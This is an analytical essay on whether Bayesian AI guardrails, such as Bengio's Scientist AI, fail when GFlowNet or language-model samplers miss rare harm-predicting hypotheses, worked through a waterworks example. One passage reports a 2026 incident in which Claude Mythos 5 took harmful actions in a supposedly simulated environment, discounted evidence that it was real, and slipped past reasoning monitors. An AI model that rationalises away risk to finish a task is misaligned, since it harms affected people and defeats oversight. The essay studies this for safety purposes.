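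Another common measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between two distributions' probabilities. The result depends on which distribution is used for the average. Averaging over the sampler's draws gives log(1/0.95), or about 0.051. This looks like a small error because A and B are each only slightly too probable and C never comes up. Averaging over the exact posterior gives infinity, because C has a posterior probability of 5 per cent and the sampler gives it none. For the sampler that finds C once in a billion draws, the two figures are about 0.051 and 0.84.

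*f-Trajectory Balance* (2026) reports that standard GFlowNet training corresponds to the divergence averaged over the sampler's draws, which is the version less sensitive to missed hypotheses. In an experiment on a grid with a reward in each of its four corners, losses based on the opposite divergence, or on a compromise between the two, led the network to find more of the corners and reach them sooner. This is encouraging, but a grid with only four rewards is a very small test.

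An engineer can't simply switch to the more sensitive measure when checking the finished sampler, because it needs draws from the target distribution. *Beyond ELBOs* (Blessing, Jia and colleagues, 2024) compared ways of evaluating samplers and found that measures averaged over the target do detect missed modes, but exact draws were available for only five of the twelve problems in its benchmark. For a guardrail, the target is the exact posterior over theories of the world, and an engineer who could draw from that would not need the sampler.

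### Why more draws don't help

A good sampler can also miss a hypothesis through bad luck. If it produces C 5 per cent of the time, as it should, the probability that 100 draws contain no C is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6 per cent. Increasing the number of draws to 1,000 makes that probability negligible, but more draws don't help if the sampler never produces C. Whether C is missing through bad luck or because the sampler never produces it, the engineer sees only a list of As and Bs.

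The list does provide evidence about the sampler. If none of 100 independent draws predicts serious harm, we can be 95 per cent confident that the sampler produces hypotheses that do so at most 3 per cent of the time. After 10,000 harmless draws, the limit falls to 0.03 per cent. These limits are correct for the waterworks sampler, which never produces such a hypothesis, but they do not apply to the posterior, which gives one a probability of 5 per cent.

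A confidence interval doesn't reveal a missed hypothesis either. In the February 2024 post, Bengio suggests using samples to put a confidence interval around the estimated risk, so that the guardrail can err on the side of caution. With 10,000 draws of A and B, the 95 per cent interval for the average harm probability runs from about 0.00176 to 0.00182, but the correct average is 0.0417. More draws would narrow the interval but still leave it far from the correct average.

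### The average and the maximum

How much damage a missed hypothesis does depends on the aggregation rule. For the averaging rule, there is a simple limit. Let F be the average harm probability over the hypotheses that the sampler finds, and M the average over those it misses. The exact average is

(1 − m) × F + m × M

where m is again the missed mass. The guardrail uses F instead, so it underestimates the risk by m × (M − F). Neither M nor F can be outside the range from zero to one, so the error is at most m. In the waterworks case, the error is 0.05 × (0.80 − 0.0018), or about 0.04.

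The maximum has no such limit. Leaving out C lowers it from 0.80 to 0.004, whatever the size of C's posterior, as long as C counts as plausible. The table shows what happens as C's posterior shrinks and A's grows by the same amount.

| Posterior of C | Average with C | Average without C | Maximum with C | Maximum without C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.04170 | 0.00179 | 0.80 | 0.004 |
| 0.01 | 0.00974 | 0.00176 | 0.80 | 0.004 |
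| 0.0001 | 0.00183 | 0.00175 | 0.80 | 0.004 |

A sampler that covers 99.99 per cent of the posterior therefore gives an almost exact average, but can be useless for finding the maximum. Even for the average, the missed mass has to be small compared with the threshold. If the threshold is 0.01, a sampler that covers 95 per cent of the posterior could miss a risk of up to 0.05, which is five times the threshold. The much lower thresholds that Bengio has in mind for major harms would require correspondingly better coverage.

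The strict rule is still at least as safe as averaging. Over any given set of hypotheses, the maximum is at least as high as the average, so at the same threshold the strict rule blocks everything that averaging blocks. But the strict rule was preferred because it would catch a danger predicted by a single improbable hypothesis, and a sampler is most likely to miss improbable hypotheses.

### How an agent finds the gaps

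The figures so far concern a single proposed action, but in practice an agent considers many. The guardrail removes those it recognises as dangerous, and the agent picks the remaining action that best serves its goal. Suppose dangerous shortcuts tend to be profitable, as when a disinfectant is cheap because it lacks an additive that protects the pipes. The most profitable actions left are then likely to include ones whose dangers the guardrail can't detect.

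Suppose one in every thousand available actions is dangerous only under hypotheses that the sampler misses. If the agent proposes an action at random, the risk that it is one of these is 0.1 per cent. If the agent looks through 5,000 actions, there is a 99.3 per cent chance that they include at least one, and the agent will propose it if that action has the highest expected profit. This can happen even if the agent knows nothing about the guardrail's weaknesses.

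In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues describe a similar effect in AI systems that plan using a model of the world. If the model is overconfident, the planner can find "false treasures", which exist only in the model. They attribute this to the usual practice of training the model to settle on one explanation, and propose the Bayesian approach as a fix, but a sampler that misses modes brings part of the problem back.

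With exact posteriors, the guarantee for the credible set holds no matter how many actions the agent considers. But if the sampler misses the true hypothesis, the guardrail allows every action that is dangerous only under that hypothesis, and the agent is more likely to find one the longer it searches.

The agent and the guardrail may also share a network. In a February 2024 post, Bengio proposes using the same estimated posterior to choose actions and to veto them, and points out that a mode missing from one use is then missing from the other. Suppose two separately trained networks each had a 10 per cent chance of missing C. If their failures were independent, both would miss it 1 per cent of the time. A single shared network would miss it 10 per cent of the time, and the guardrail would add no protection against that mistake. The agent proposes the disinfectant and the guardrail approves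 it because neither has a hypothesis on which the crust dissolves.

Asking the network directly about harm doesn't reveal a missed hypothesis. Bengio wants it to answer questions such as "If this action causes harm, which hypothesis is probably true?" For the disinfectant, exact posteriors would give C a probability of 96 per cent. A network without C would give B 59 per cent and A 41 per cent, and both would look like reasonable explanations of a very unlikely accident.

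Sharing a network with the guardrail has the advantage that the agent cannot deliberately exploit a danger the guardrail misses, because the agent misses it too. However, the agent can still choose the dangerous action by accident because the action looks profitable.

LawZero's plans still include a check of this kind. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, suggest that "another instance of the SAI itself" could screen out questions from the public that would be dangerous to answer. If the two instances are copies of one trained network, they miss the same hypotheses. Training the second one separately might help, but Younis and colleagues warn that networks trained towards the same target can settle on the same modes even from different random starting points.

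### Does more computing power solve the problem?

Bengio's main reply is that more computation could, in principle, drive the training errors to zero, which he calls a "nice theoretical reassurance" in the February 2024 post. According to the 2025 paper, this is because the loss is exactly zero only when the network reproduces the exact posterior. The network also trains on examples it generates itself, so it can keep improving without new data, whereas ordinary language models eventually run short of human text to imitate.

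The argument is correct if the loss covers every hypothesis, including those the sampler never produces. LawZero's 2026 safety argument has the same gap between theory and measurement. In it, Bengio and colleagues write that approximation errors appear as "elevated loss or uncertainty". That is true of their theoretical loss, which compares the network with the exact posterior on every question, but not necessarily of the loss on a training run. The waterworks network doesn't seem uncertain either.

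The 2026 argument also assumes, without proof, that the network's answers converge on the exact posterior. Even then, the convergence applies to the mix of questions that come up in use, so errors become rare but don't disappear. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a network with finite training may remain overconfident on some rare questions. An agent that searches thousands of actions for the most profitable one could make those questions more common.

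A GFlowNet converges only if its training draws have full support, meaning that every hypothesis has some chance of being drawn. This is easy to arrange in theory. In *Learning GFlowNets from partial episodes for improved convergence and stability* (2022), for example, the network sometimes takes a random step instead of following its learned policy. If it does this 5 per cent of the time and has ten options at each step, every option has a probability of at least 0.005. But if a hypothesis requires five steps that the network would otherwise never take, its probability is 0.005 to the power of five, and training would need about 320 billion draws on average to reach it once.

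More generally, Younis and colleagues argue that the expected number of draws needed to reach a neglected hypothesis is one divided by the probability of drawing it. That number grows exponentially with each improbable step the hypothesis requires. Larger batches barely help, because the extra draws come from the same sampler and mostly repeat what it has already found. More computing power helps if it is used to reach new hypotheses, and Bengio proposes training on draws from a second, more exploratory generator.

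He also suggests that the guardrail could use more computation on difficult decisions, as the Go program AlphaGo does when it explores possible continuations before choosing a move. This would help if the extra search included hypotheses to which the network assigns a low probability. The guardrail would also need a way to identify difficult decisions. The disinfectant case looks easy because its estimated risk is less than a fifth of the threshold.

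Generalisation is the best hope for a solution that needs less computation. A network that has learned to describe the disinfectant's effect as a rate of wear might generate a higher rate, and so arrive at C without having seen it. This depends on how regular the space of hypotheses is. Xu proved that without any assumption of regularity, no finite number of checks can rule out missing probability. For any set of checked points, two distributions can agree at all of them to within the computer's precision, even though a sampler could miss almost none of one and almost all of the other. Real theories of the world are surely more regular than that worst case, but evidence that they are regular enough would have to come from outside the sampler's draws, which are the same whether or not C exists.

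## Is the hypothesis missing from the prior or only from the sampler?

An engineer who finds only A and B among the waterworks sampler's draws can't tell why C is absent, and the remedy depends on the reason. In their 2026 safety argument, Bengio and colleagues separate two sources of error. The exact posterior can be wrong because of "misspecification, insufficient data, or a bad prior", and limited computing power can make the network a poor approximation of that posterior. For the guardrail, it helps to divide these two sources further into four cases.

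C may have a prior of zero. Suppose the system describes the crust only by its number of worn patches, up to ten. It can express A and B, but not that the whole crust dissolves. Since the posterior is proportional to prior times likelihood, C's posterior stays at zero whatever data the plant records. Statisticians call a prior misspecified if it excludes the true hypothesis.

C may instead have a very small prior. If its description takes 20 bits, the simplicity prior gives it about one in a million instead of 0.25. If A gets the difference and the records are the same as before, C's posterior is about 0.00000015, and a credible set with α = 0.02 leaves it out. In this case, evidence can still bring C into the set. The test comes out positive with probability 0.5 under C and 0.1 under A and B, so if C is true, about 23 such tests would typically be enough.

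The sampler may never draw C, even if C still has its original posterior of 0.05. New tests can raise C's exact posterior without making the sampler draw it.

Finally, C may be a represented hypothesis, meaning that the running system can produce and weigh it, but the system may give it the wrong harm probability. If the network fails to connect bare lead pipes with lead in the tap water, it might give C a harm probability of 0.004 instead of the correct 0.80. The average is then about 0.0019 and the maximum 0.004, so the disinfectant passes under both rules.

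| Case | More data | More computing power | Richer language for hypotheses | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C has zero prior | No help | No help | Necessary | Nobody can write C in the system's language |
| C falls below the cut-off | Helps if C predicts the data differently | Makes a lower cut-off affordable | Helps if it shortens C | C scores far below A and B |
| The sampler misses C | No reliable help | Helps if it reaches new hypotheses | Helps if it makes C easier to build | C scores well but never turns up |
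| C's harm is overlooked or discounted | Little help | Helps if spent on working out consequences | Little help | A separate question about C gets a different answer |

To apply the last column, someone writes C in the system's language, if that is possible, and the computer scores it. With the original figures, C scores one-fourteenth as high as A, so if C never appears in thousands of draws, the problem is in the sampler. This test only works for someone who has already thought of C. Whether the cases can be distinguished from data alone is a separate question.

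### The closest hypothesis can be wrong about harm

A zero prior would matter less if the posterior settled on a good substitute for the truth. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that under certain conditions the posterior concentrates on a particular set of hypotheses even if none of them is true. These are the hypotheses with the smallest relative entropy from the truth, a connection that *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017) credits to Berk. Relative entropy, also called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is averaged here over the true distribution and is zero if the hypothesis predicts the observations perfectly.

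Suppose C is true but has zero prior, and the plant inspects a short stretch of pipe every week. The chance of finding loose crust is 0.5 in reality, 0.2 under B and 0.1 under A. The relative entropy from the truth is 0.22 for B and 0.51 for A, so B is closer to the truth. After 50 inspections, the odds of B against A are typically around 600,000 to one. The guardrail is then almost certain of B, and further inspections make it more certain. It puts the probability of harm at 0.004, while the true figure is 0.80.

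The 2024 paper on the Bayesian oracle uses this result without naming Berk. Bengio and colleagues write that if the truth is not among the hypotheses, the closest ones can take its place in Proposition 3.1, which shows that the posterior converges on the truth. That is reasonable for the posterior, but it changes what the harm bound means. With B in place of the truth, the proof of Proposition 3.3 shows that the guardrail's harm probability is eventually at least as high as B's, which is 0.004. The proof no longer relates the guardrail's probability to the true one, 0.80.

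In this example, comparing B with the records would show that B is wrong, because half the inspections find loose crust and B predicts a fifth. But relative entropy measures a hypothesis's fit only to the data the plant collects. If all the records date from before the new disinfectant, A may match them perfectly and have a relative entropy of zero, although it is wrong about the new chemical's effects. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) makes this dependence explicit by defining the closest models relative to how often the learner takes each action. A different hypothesis might become the closest after the plant switches chemicals, but people would already be drinking the water.

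Bengio and colleagues describe a harder version, in which two hypotheses agree on every observation but define harm differently. For the waterworks, harm could be lead in the water under one hypothesis and a lead reading on the plant's meter under the other. While the meter works, no data can separate them, so the ratio of their posteriors stays equal to the ratio of their priors. Bengio and colleagues propose making α small enough to keep both in the credible set, so that the guardrail can block an action that would disable the meter. This requires both to be in the prior. If the prior contains only the meter hypothesis, that hypothesis fits all the data, and disabling the meter looks like a way to prevent harm.

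The posterior may never settle. Berk gave an example in which it doesn't converge, and the oracle paper's appendix contains another, using coins. The true coin is fair, but the only hypotheses with a prior above zero are two equally biased coins, one towards heads and one towards tails. Suppose they land heads 75 and 25 per cent of the time. Each head then multiplies the odds in favour of the first coin by three, and each tail divides them by three, so 55 heads in 100 tosses, an ordinary result for a fair coin, gives odds of 59,049 to one. A later run of tails can reverse them, and if the tossing never stops, the probability of each hypothesis comes arbitrarily close to 1 infinitely often. If only one of the two predicted harm, a strict guardrail with α = 0.01 would switch, with high confidence each time, between blocking and approving the same action.

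### When the posterior avoids the closest hypothesis

Later theorems, including the one in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, extend Berk's result to much larger sets of hypotheses, but they all need conditions. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2017) showed by experiment that Bayesian inference can fail badly in an ordinary statistical problem.

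They used linear regression, which predicts a quantity as a weighted sum of other measurements plus random noise. Their 51 models used between 0 and 50 measurements, and each assumed that the noise variance was the same for every data point. In the simulated data, the quantity depended on four measurements, and a fair coin toss determined how each data point was generated. On heads, every value was zero. On tails, the measurements were random and the noise had twice the variance it had in a control experiment. None of the models could represent this variation in noise, but the four-measurement model contained the distribution closest to the truth, which had the correct weights, and the model had substantial prior probability.

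Over 30 runs, standard Bayesian updating did very well in the control experiment, where the noise was even. With uneven noise, it put most of its posterior on models with far too many measurements, predicted poorly and underestimated its errors. It eventually recovered, but later with a limit of 100 measurements than with a limit of 50. The researchers suspect that it would never recover with no limit, but they didn't prove this.

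This happens because a mixture of bad hypotheses can fit the data better than the best single one. A weighted combination of many models can make precise predictions at zero and vague ones elsewhere, which no single model can do. The combination therefore scored very well on the easy points, and the posterior put more weight on the complicated models that made this possible. After about 90 data points, the combination led the best single distribution by a margin that would have had a probability of less than one in ten trillion if the models and prior had been right.

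This matters for the strict rule, which takes its harm probabilities from individual hypotheses. A system can predict the records well on average even when every hypothesis in its credible set describes the world poorly.

Grünwald and van Ommen also tested a repair called SafeBayes, which raises the likelihood to a power between zero and one so that the data change the posterior more slowly. It chooses the power by checking how well single hypotheses, rather than their mixture, predict each new data point. In the experiments, it performed far better than standard updating when the models were wrong and almost as well when they were right. The researchers admit that their main example was "evilly chosen", but a milder version of the problem persisted when they made the data less extreme. For the waterworks, SafeBayes would at best bring the posterior back to B, because it can't give any probability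 to a C that the system has no way to express.

### A prior over all computer programs

Bengio's proposal avoids most zero priors by allowing any computer program as a hypothesis. The idea goes back to Ray Solomonoff, who in 1964 suggested predicting with a weighted mixture of all computable hypotheses. Sterkenburg (2026) explains in *Solomonoff induction* that if the true hypothesis is computable, the mixture's predictions converge on the true probabilities with probability one.

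There is also a guarantee that holds for every sequence of data, whatever produced it. If hypothesis i has weight w(i), the mixture gives any sequence at least w(i) times the probability that hypothesis i gives it, because hypothesis i is one term in the sum. Taking logarithms,

loss of the mixture − loss of hypothesis i ≤ −log w(i)

where the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the data. With a simplicity prior and logarithms to base 2, the right side is simply the length of the hypothesis in bits. If C takes 20 bits, the mixture's total loss never exceeds C's by more than 20 bits, however long the town keeps records.

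But no computer can run this mixture. The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that no computable method can learn every computable pattern, and Sterkenburg gives a short version of the proof. For any program that predicts sequences of zeros and ones, we can construct a sequence by always choosing a next digit to which the program gives a probability of at most one half. This sequence is computable because the program is. The program loses at least one bit at every step, while a hypothesis that states the rule for the sequence loses nothing.

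A trained sampler and its network are together a computable method, so they must fail on some patterns to which the ideal prior gives a positive probability. Allowing every program therefore turns the zero-prior case into the sampler case, where C has a positive prior probability but the running system may never produce it. Putnam's proof rules out a sampler that covers everything the prior covers. It doesn't show that samplers will miss theories about pipes, because its sequence is constructed to defeat one particular program.

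The choice of programming language matters too. C might take two bits in a language with a word for "dissolve" and 20 in one without, enough to lower its posterior from 0.05 to far below the cut-off. Defenders of the universal prior reply that predictions made with different languages converge in the long run, and that computers can approximate the prior. According to *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022), these replies conflict, because someone who relies on computable approximations can no longer appeal to the convergence.

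### Truths outside the list, or too long to reach

Even a prior over all programs excludes the truth if no program can describe it. Sterkenburg points out that considering only computable patterns is itself an assumption about nature, and a hard one to evaluate. The usual defence is the guarantee on total loss, which holds even when nature is uncomputable. The guarantee is little help for a guardrail, because it concerns predictions of observations. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that when the prior excludes the truth, probabilities may be badly calibrated and estimates of hidden variables and causal structure may be wrong, even though total loss stays bounded. A guardrail needs calibrated probabilities and accurate estimates to judge an action that nobody has tried.

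*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that the ideal system, an agent weighing all computable universes, is not itself computable in the required sense, so its hypotheses don't include a universe that contains it. The paper proposes a different class of hypotheses to fix this. This problem seems less pressing than the others because a real guardrail is an ordinary program, which a computable hypothesis can include.

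The length of the hypothesis is a more practical worry. Bengio assumes in his February 2024 post that the correct hypothesis has a "reasonable and finite description length". A finite length is enough for a prior above zero, but the hypothesis may still be too long to find or to confirm as true. The waterworks test with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1 gives an average of about 0.74 bits of evidence for C when C is true. If C were a million bits longer than A, the town would need about 1.4 million tests to make up the difference.

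This exaggerates the problem if the hypotheses share most of their content. A, B and C could all contain the same million-bit description of the town and differ only in a sentence about the crust. The shared bits cancel when we compare their posteriors, but not in the credible-set guarantee, because the limit on α depends on the true hypothesis's own prior. The posterior may therefore be sensible even when the required α is extremely small. Restricting the list to hypotheses that share the description would solve this, provided the description is correct.

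### A hypothesis that the system has but discounts

A hypothesis can also be short but have consequences that nobody can work out. Bengio's example is quantum physics. Its laws are compact, but exact calculations become infeasible beyond a few atoms, so chemists rely on approximations. A guardrail could have a correct theory of how the disinfectant's molecules behave and still fail to infer from it that the water will contain lead. More computing power might help, but only if the system uses it to work out that consequence.

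A system may also have the dangerous hypothesis, recognise the evidence for it, and still set the hypothesis aside. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic published an assessment of incidents in which its Claude models took harmful actions during security tests. The testers had told the models that their environment was simulated, but because of a configuration error it was real. The assessment's most detailed evidence concerns the model Claude Mythos 5.

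Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the run, without the preceding context, and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79 per cent of the pieces to be probably real. During the run itself, the model clearly identified incoming evidence as real in about 1 per cent of its steps, described it as part of the simulation in 72 per cent, and didn't address the question in the rest. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because Anthropic put the question directly only to the copies. But the gap is large, and it shows that the model could recognise the evidence as real.

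Recognising that its surroundings might be real was not enough to change what the model did. Researchers reran the model from a point just before a harmful step, with stronger signs that its surroundings were real. The share of runs in which it mentioned this possibility rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it went ahead with the step about as often as before, in roughly 45 per cent of runs. Only an unambiguous statement that the target was real stopped it from continuing by the same route.

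In one follow-up, the model wrote that its target had a 5 per cent probability of being real. When asked why it was continuing, it described the figure as a "lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1 or 2 per cent at most. Hypothesis C's posterior is also 5 per cent, which is enough for both rules to block the disinfectant. If a system lowers such a probability when it would block an action, either rule fails even though the system still has the hypothesis.

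Claude was an agent trying to finish a task, and Anthropic describes its reasoning as biased towards continuing, although Anthropic found no single cause in training. Scientist AI would have no task of its own, which should remove that motive, but an agent's arguments could still influence it. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. The monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the reasoning that the surroundings were simulated. A guardrail could reduce this risk by estimating the harm under each hypothesis separately, without seeing the agent's case for the action. For the waterworks, it would estimate the chance of lead getting into the water if the crust dissolves before it sees why the agent thinks the crust will hold.

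## How much of the plausible set do present samplers find?

Nobody has built a sampler that covers theories of the world in general, so nobody knows how many plausible hypotheses one would miss. The closest evidence comes from two narrower kinds of system: GFlowNets that infer causal graphs and language models that propose explanations. GFlowNets do very well on problems small enough to check, but the checks become much weaker as the problems grow. Language models draw on far more knowledge but tend to repeat the same few explanations.

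### Causal graphs with five variables

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects, and the arrows never form a loop. Each graph is a hypothesis about what causes what. There are 29,281 possible graphs for five variables. A computer can score them all and divide each score by the total, Z, to get the exact posterior.

*Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks* (Deleu, Góis, Bengio and colleagues, 2022) tested a GFlowNet on such problems. The researchers generated 20 random graphs and simulated 100 data points from each. For each dataset, they trained the network and compared its draws with the exact posterior on features that many graphs share, such as an arrow from one variable to another or a chain of arrows between them. The network's probabilities for these features correlated strongly with the exact ones.

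Deleu and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Bayesian Inference of Graphical Structure and Parameters*, repeated the test with a network that also infers the strength of each causal effect. The correlation for arrows was 0.998, and the typical error in an arrow's probability was 0.018, compared with 0.215 for the best competing method. *gfnx* (2025), a software library for GFlowNets, includes a test of this kind with 20 random graphs and 100 data points for each.

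These results show that a GFlowNet can learn a posterior accurately, but they don't rule out small gaps. An arrow's probability is the total posterior of the graphs that contain it. If the network missed graphs with a total posterior of 0.01 and drew the rest in the right proportions, no arrow's probability would be wrong by more than 0.01, which is less than the typical error. Yet in the waterworks case, a posterior of 0.01 is enough for hypothesis C to make the strict rule block the disinfectant. The search is also easy with only five variables, because a training run of a million draws could visit every graph 34 times.

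### Larger graphs

The number of possible graphs grows so fast that researchers soon have to replace the exact posterior with something weaker.

| Variables | Possible graphs | What researchers compared the sampler with |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 29,281 | The exact posterior |
| 11 | about 3 × 10^22 | Exact probabilities of single arrows |
| 13 | about 2 × 10^31 | The graph that generated the data |
| 20 | more than 10^57 | The graph that generated the data, and new data |
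| 61 | more than 10^550 | New data |

The 11-variable comparison comes from Deleu and colleagues' 2022 paper. It used 5,400 measurements of 11 proteins in human immune cells, some of them taken after an intervention. An earlier study had calculated the exact probability of each arrow without listing the graphs. Each method's score measures how well its probabilities separated the arrows in a reference network from the rest, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The exact posterior scored 0.816, the GFlowNet 0.700 and a Markov chain method 0.665. Some of the gap between the exact posterior and the GFlowNet may come from differences between the two studies. Apart from that, the gap means that the GFlowNet's probabilities were noticeably wrong, but it doesn't show whether the GFlowNet missed good graphs or gave them the wrong weights.

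In a second experiment on the protein data, without interventions, the GFlowNet produced many different kinds of graphs but missed a group of equivalent graphs that scored higher than any group in its sample. The Markov chain method found that group. The researchers also report that their method may have difficulty as the amount of data grows, which is a concern for a guardrail meant to learn from as much data as possible.

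In the 2023 paper's 61-variable problem, which concerned the activity of 61 genes, the GFlowNet predicted new measurements better than two Markov chain methods did. But a sampler can predict well on average and still miss a rare hypothesis. On a problem with 20 variables, the researchers checked the posterior more directly. They took 1,000 of the network's own draws and compared each draw's probability with its score. The two rose together almost as they should, and the researchers concluded that the approximation was accurate, "at least around the modes it captures". That qualification matters because a sampler that misses a mode can still pass any check based only on its own draws.

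*Loss-Guided Auxiliary Agents for Overcoming Mode Collapse in GFlowNets* (Malek, Sharma and Lahlou, 2025) reports that GFlowNets often get stuck in the first modes they discover. In its tests on causal graphs, the score for separating true arrows from false ones under standard training fell from 0.72 with 5 variables to 0.56 with 13, which is little better than guessing. The graphs sampled with 13 variables differed from the true graph at about 64 of the 78 pairs of variables.

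These poor figures don't show how much of the posterior the sampler missed. Karimi Mamaghan, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges and Considerations in the Evaluation of Bayesian Causal Discovery*, applied the usual measures to the exact posterior on five-variable problems. When there were about as many data points as variables, the exact posterior scored worse than its approximations. With so little data, many graphs remain plausible and a correct sampler has to draw all of them, but the measures give better scores to graphs closer to the true one. The measures were more reliable with much more data.

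Better tests are possible. *Scaling Up Bayesian DAG Sampling* (Nikzad, Zhilkin and colleagues, 2025) states that exact algorithms work for up to about twenty variables. GFlowNet researchers usually stop at five. For larger graphs, a very long Markov chain run might find modes that a GFlowNet missed, although it can get stuck too. The paper's Markov chain program takes more than 500 steps per microsecond on a network of 441 variables.

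Recent GFlowNet research has not moved to much larger hypotheses. Raykov and Veiga (2026), in *Information-Geometric Forward Policy Training in GFlowNets*, propose a better way of updating the network and test it on the protein data that Deleu and colleagues used in 2022. They still describe it as a basic difficulty that the sampler rarely visits some regions.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have tried only short, domain-specific theories. A theory in the form of a graph, with arrows between variables, takes about 15 bits to specify for 5 variables, 104 bits for 13 and at least 1,830 bits for 61. Even the longest of these only lists arrows between variables that people chose in advance. A theory of the waterworks would also have to determine which variables matter, and the plant might not record the crust inside the pipes.

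### Language models as a source of hypotheses

In the short term, Bengio and colleagues plan to fine-tune an existing language model to generate hypotheses. The model has already learned a lot about chemistry and plumbing, so even if nobody has defined a variable for it, the model could suggest that a disinfectant might dissolve the crust. But it might keep suggesting the same few explanations.

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *HypoSpace*, measured this on problems for which they had listed every valid answer in advance. In one task, a model learns which variables respond when an experimenter disturbs one of them, and proposes a causal graph that fits. In another, it sees how the traits of two parents determine a trait of their offspring, and proposes a logical formula. The researchers usually let the model make as many proposals as there were valid answers, and counted how many different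 valid answers it found.

| Model | Graphs with 6 variables | Problem with 160 valid graphs | Hardest logic problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 99.2% | 71.2% | 48.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.2% | 72.4% | 47.4% |
| Grok-4 | 99.8% | 57.7% | 36.5% |
| GPT-4o | 6.7% | not tested | 14.1% |

On the problem with 160 valid graphs, all the proposals were valid, so the three models missed graphs only because they repeated others. Some repetition is expected, since a sampler that drew uniformly at random, with replacement, would find only about 63 per cent of the 160 graphs on average in 160 draws. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both found more than that.

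Allowing more proposals gave more worrying results. With three times as many draws as valid answers, the even sampler would find about 95 per cent of them. When Chen and colleagues allowed three models that many proposals on the hardest logic problems, GPT-4o's share fell slightly to 13 per cent, Claude Opus 4's rose slightly to 26 per cent, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's dropped to 37 per cent. Many proposals were invalid, but probably not enough to explain such a large gap. Making the models' output more random did not consistently help either.

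A model that strongly favours a few hypotheses would mostly repeat them. Chen and colleagues show that the expected number of different hypotheses is at most the number of favourites plus the number of draws multiplied by the total probability of all other hypotheses. If ten favourites have 99.9 per cent of the probability, 1,000 draws produce at most 11 different hypotheses on average.

In the logic task, the models favoured simple formulas. None of the seven tested found any valid formula with four or five logical operators. In one problem with 40 valid formulas, Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped at 23 and Grok-4 at 22 because they had enough formulas. GPT-4o found nine and described its list as complete.

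But many of the missed formulas would not matter to a guardrail, because the benchmark often counts several ways of writing the same rule as different hypotheses. Two yes-or-no inputs allow only 16 possible rules for the output. The problem with 40 valid formulas had a single observation, which leaves eight rules, so GPT-4o's nine formulas could have covered them all. Bengio's simplicity prior would also give longer formulas less weight, whereas the benchmark counts all valid answers equally, so its percentages are not shares of the posterior. The results are also for models from 2024 and 2025, and later ones may well do better, as GPT-5 did compared with GPT-4o.

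Chen and colleagues also tried asking the models for formulas of each level of complexity in turn. Four of the seven models then found a larger share of the valid formulas, by 4 to 9 percentage points, and Grok-4 found 17 per cent of the complex ones. The other three found a smaller share, and DeepSeek-R1's fell by 19 points. The researchers had divided the requests among the levels according to the true number of valid formulas at each, information a guardrail would not have.

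### Do different models have different ideas?

If language models missed different hypotheses, a guardrail could find more of them by combining several models. Combining models would not have helped with the complex logic formulas, because all seven models missed them under ordinary prompting. Other evidence comes from open-ended writing tasks, which don't ask for explanations of data but do show how often models produce the same idea.

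Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models. They converted each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. For any two models, the average similarity of their responses was between 0.71 and 0.82, where 1 is the maximum.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, showed that this is partly because the responses answer the same request. Two responses to the same request typically had a similarity of about 0.7 even when they expressed different ideas. However, pairs in the original study had a similarity above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas.

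Schaeffer and colleagues counted the ideas in 2,150 responses that 43 of the original models gave when asked for a metaphor involving time. About 90 per cent compared time to a river. There were 144 different comparisons in all, although many came from one model that answered with long lists. The models may be no narrower than people, since the river is an old and common human metaphor and neither study has a reliable set of human answers for comparison. Even so, a guardrail could miss the hypothesis that predicts harm if it were one of the rare ones.

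Schaeffer and colleagues then tried five rewordings of the request on 15 newer models and 12 topics. One told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. The embeddings became much more varied, and one measure of their spread more than tripled. Among classifiable responses, the most common idea's share fell from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent under the strongest rewordings. But the effective number of ideas, which is the number of equally common ideas that would give the same diversity, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a rise that could be due to chance. This count is uncertain because the rewordings also produced more responses that didn't fit any category. Still, a guardrail that used embeddings to measure variety could count ten wordings of one hypothesis as ten hypotheses.

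## Can a separate estimator notice what the hypothesis generator leaves out?

Every generator tested so far leaves out some hypotheses, so it matters whether another part of the system can compensate. LawZero's 2026 design splits the Scientist AI into two parts. Fornasiere and colleagues describe them in their March overview as a generator, which proposes hypotheses and arguments, and an estimator, which only gives probabilities. Bengio and colleagues call them the Explainer and the Predictor in the 2026 safety argument.

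Suppose the waterworks guardrail has to estimate how likely the new disinfectant is to put lead in the tap water. The estimator can calculate this probability directly, in one pass through its network. Alternatively, the generator can first write a few relevant statements, such as "the crust stays intact". The estimator then gives the probability that each statement is true and the probability of lead in each case, and the system averages the results over several sets of statements. The system can also show people the statements as an explanation.

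LawZero also labels each record in the training data with its source. If a supplier writes in a brochure that the disinfectant is gentle on pipes, the data records this as the supplier's claim. Only measurements, program outputs and proofs go in as facts. When the system has to explain why someone made a claim, one of the generator's statements must be that the claim is true. So if a plumber once wrote that the chemical dissolves the crust, training on that record would make the estimator give hypothesis C a probability. But the generator doesn't have to include C when the guardrail later runs a query about lead, and the rule doesn't help with hypotheses that nobody has written down.

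Training also has to be "consequence invariant", meaning it rewards the estimator for explaining a fixed set of past data and never for the effects of its answers. This removes an incentive to hide C, but the system can still leave C out by accident.

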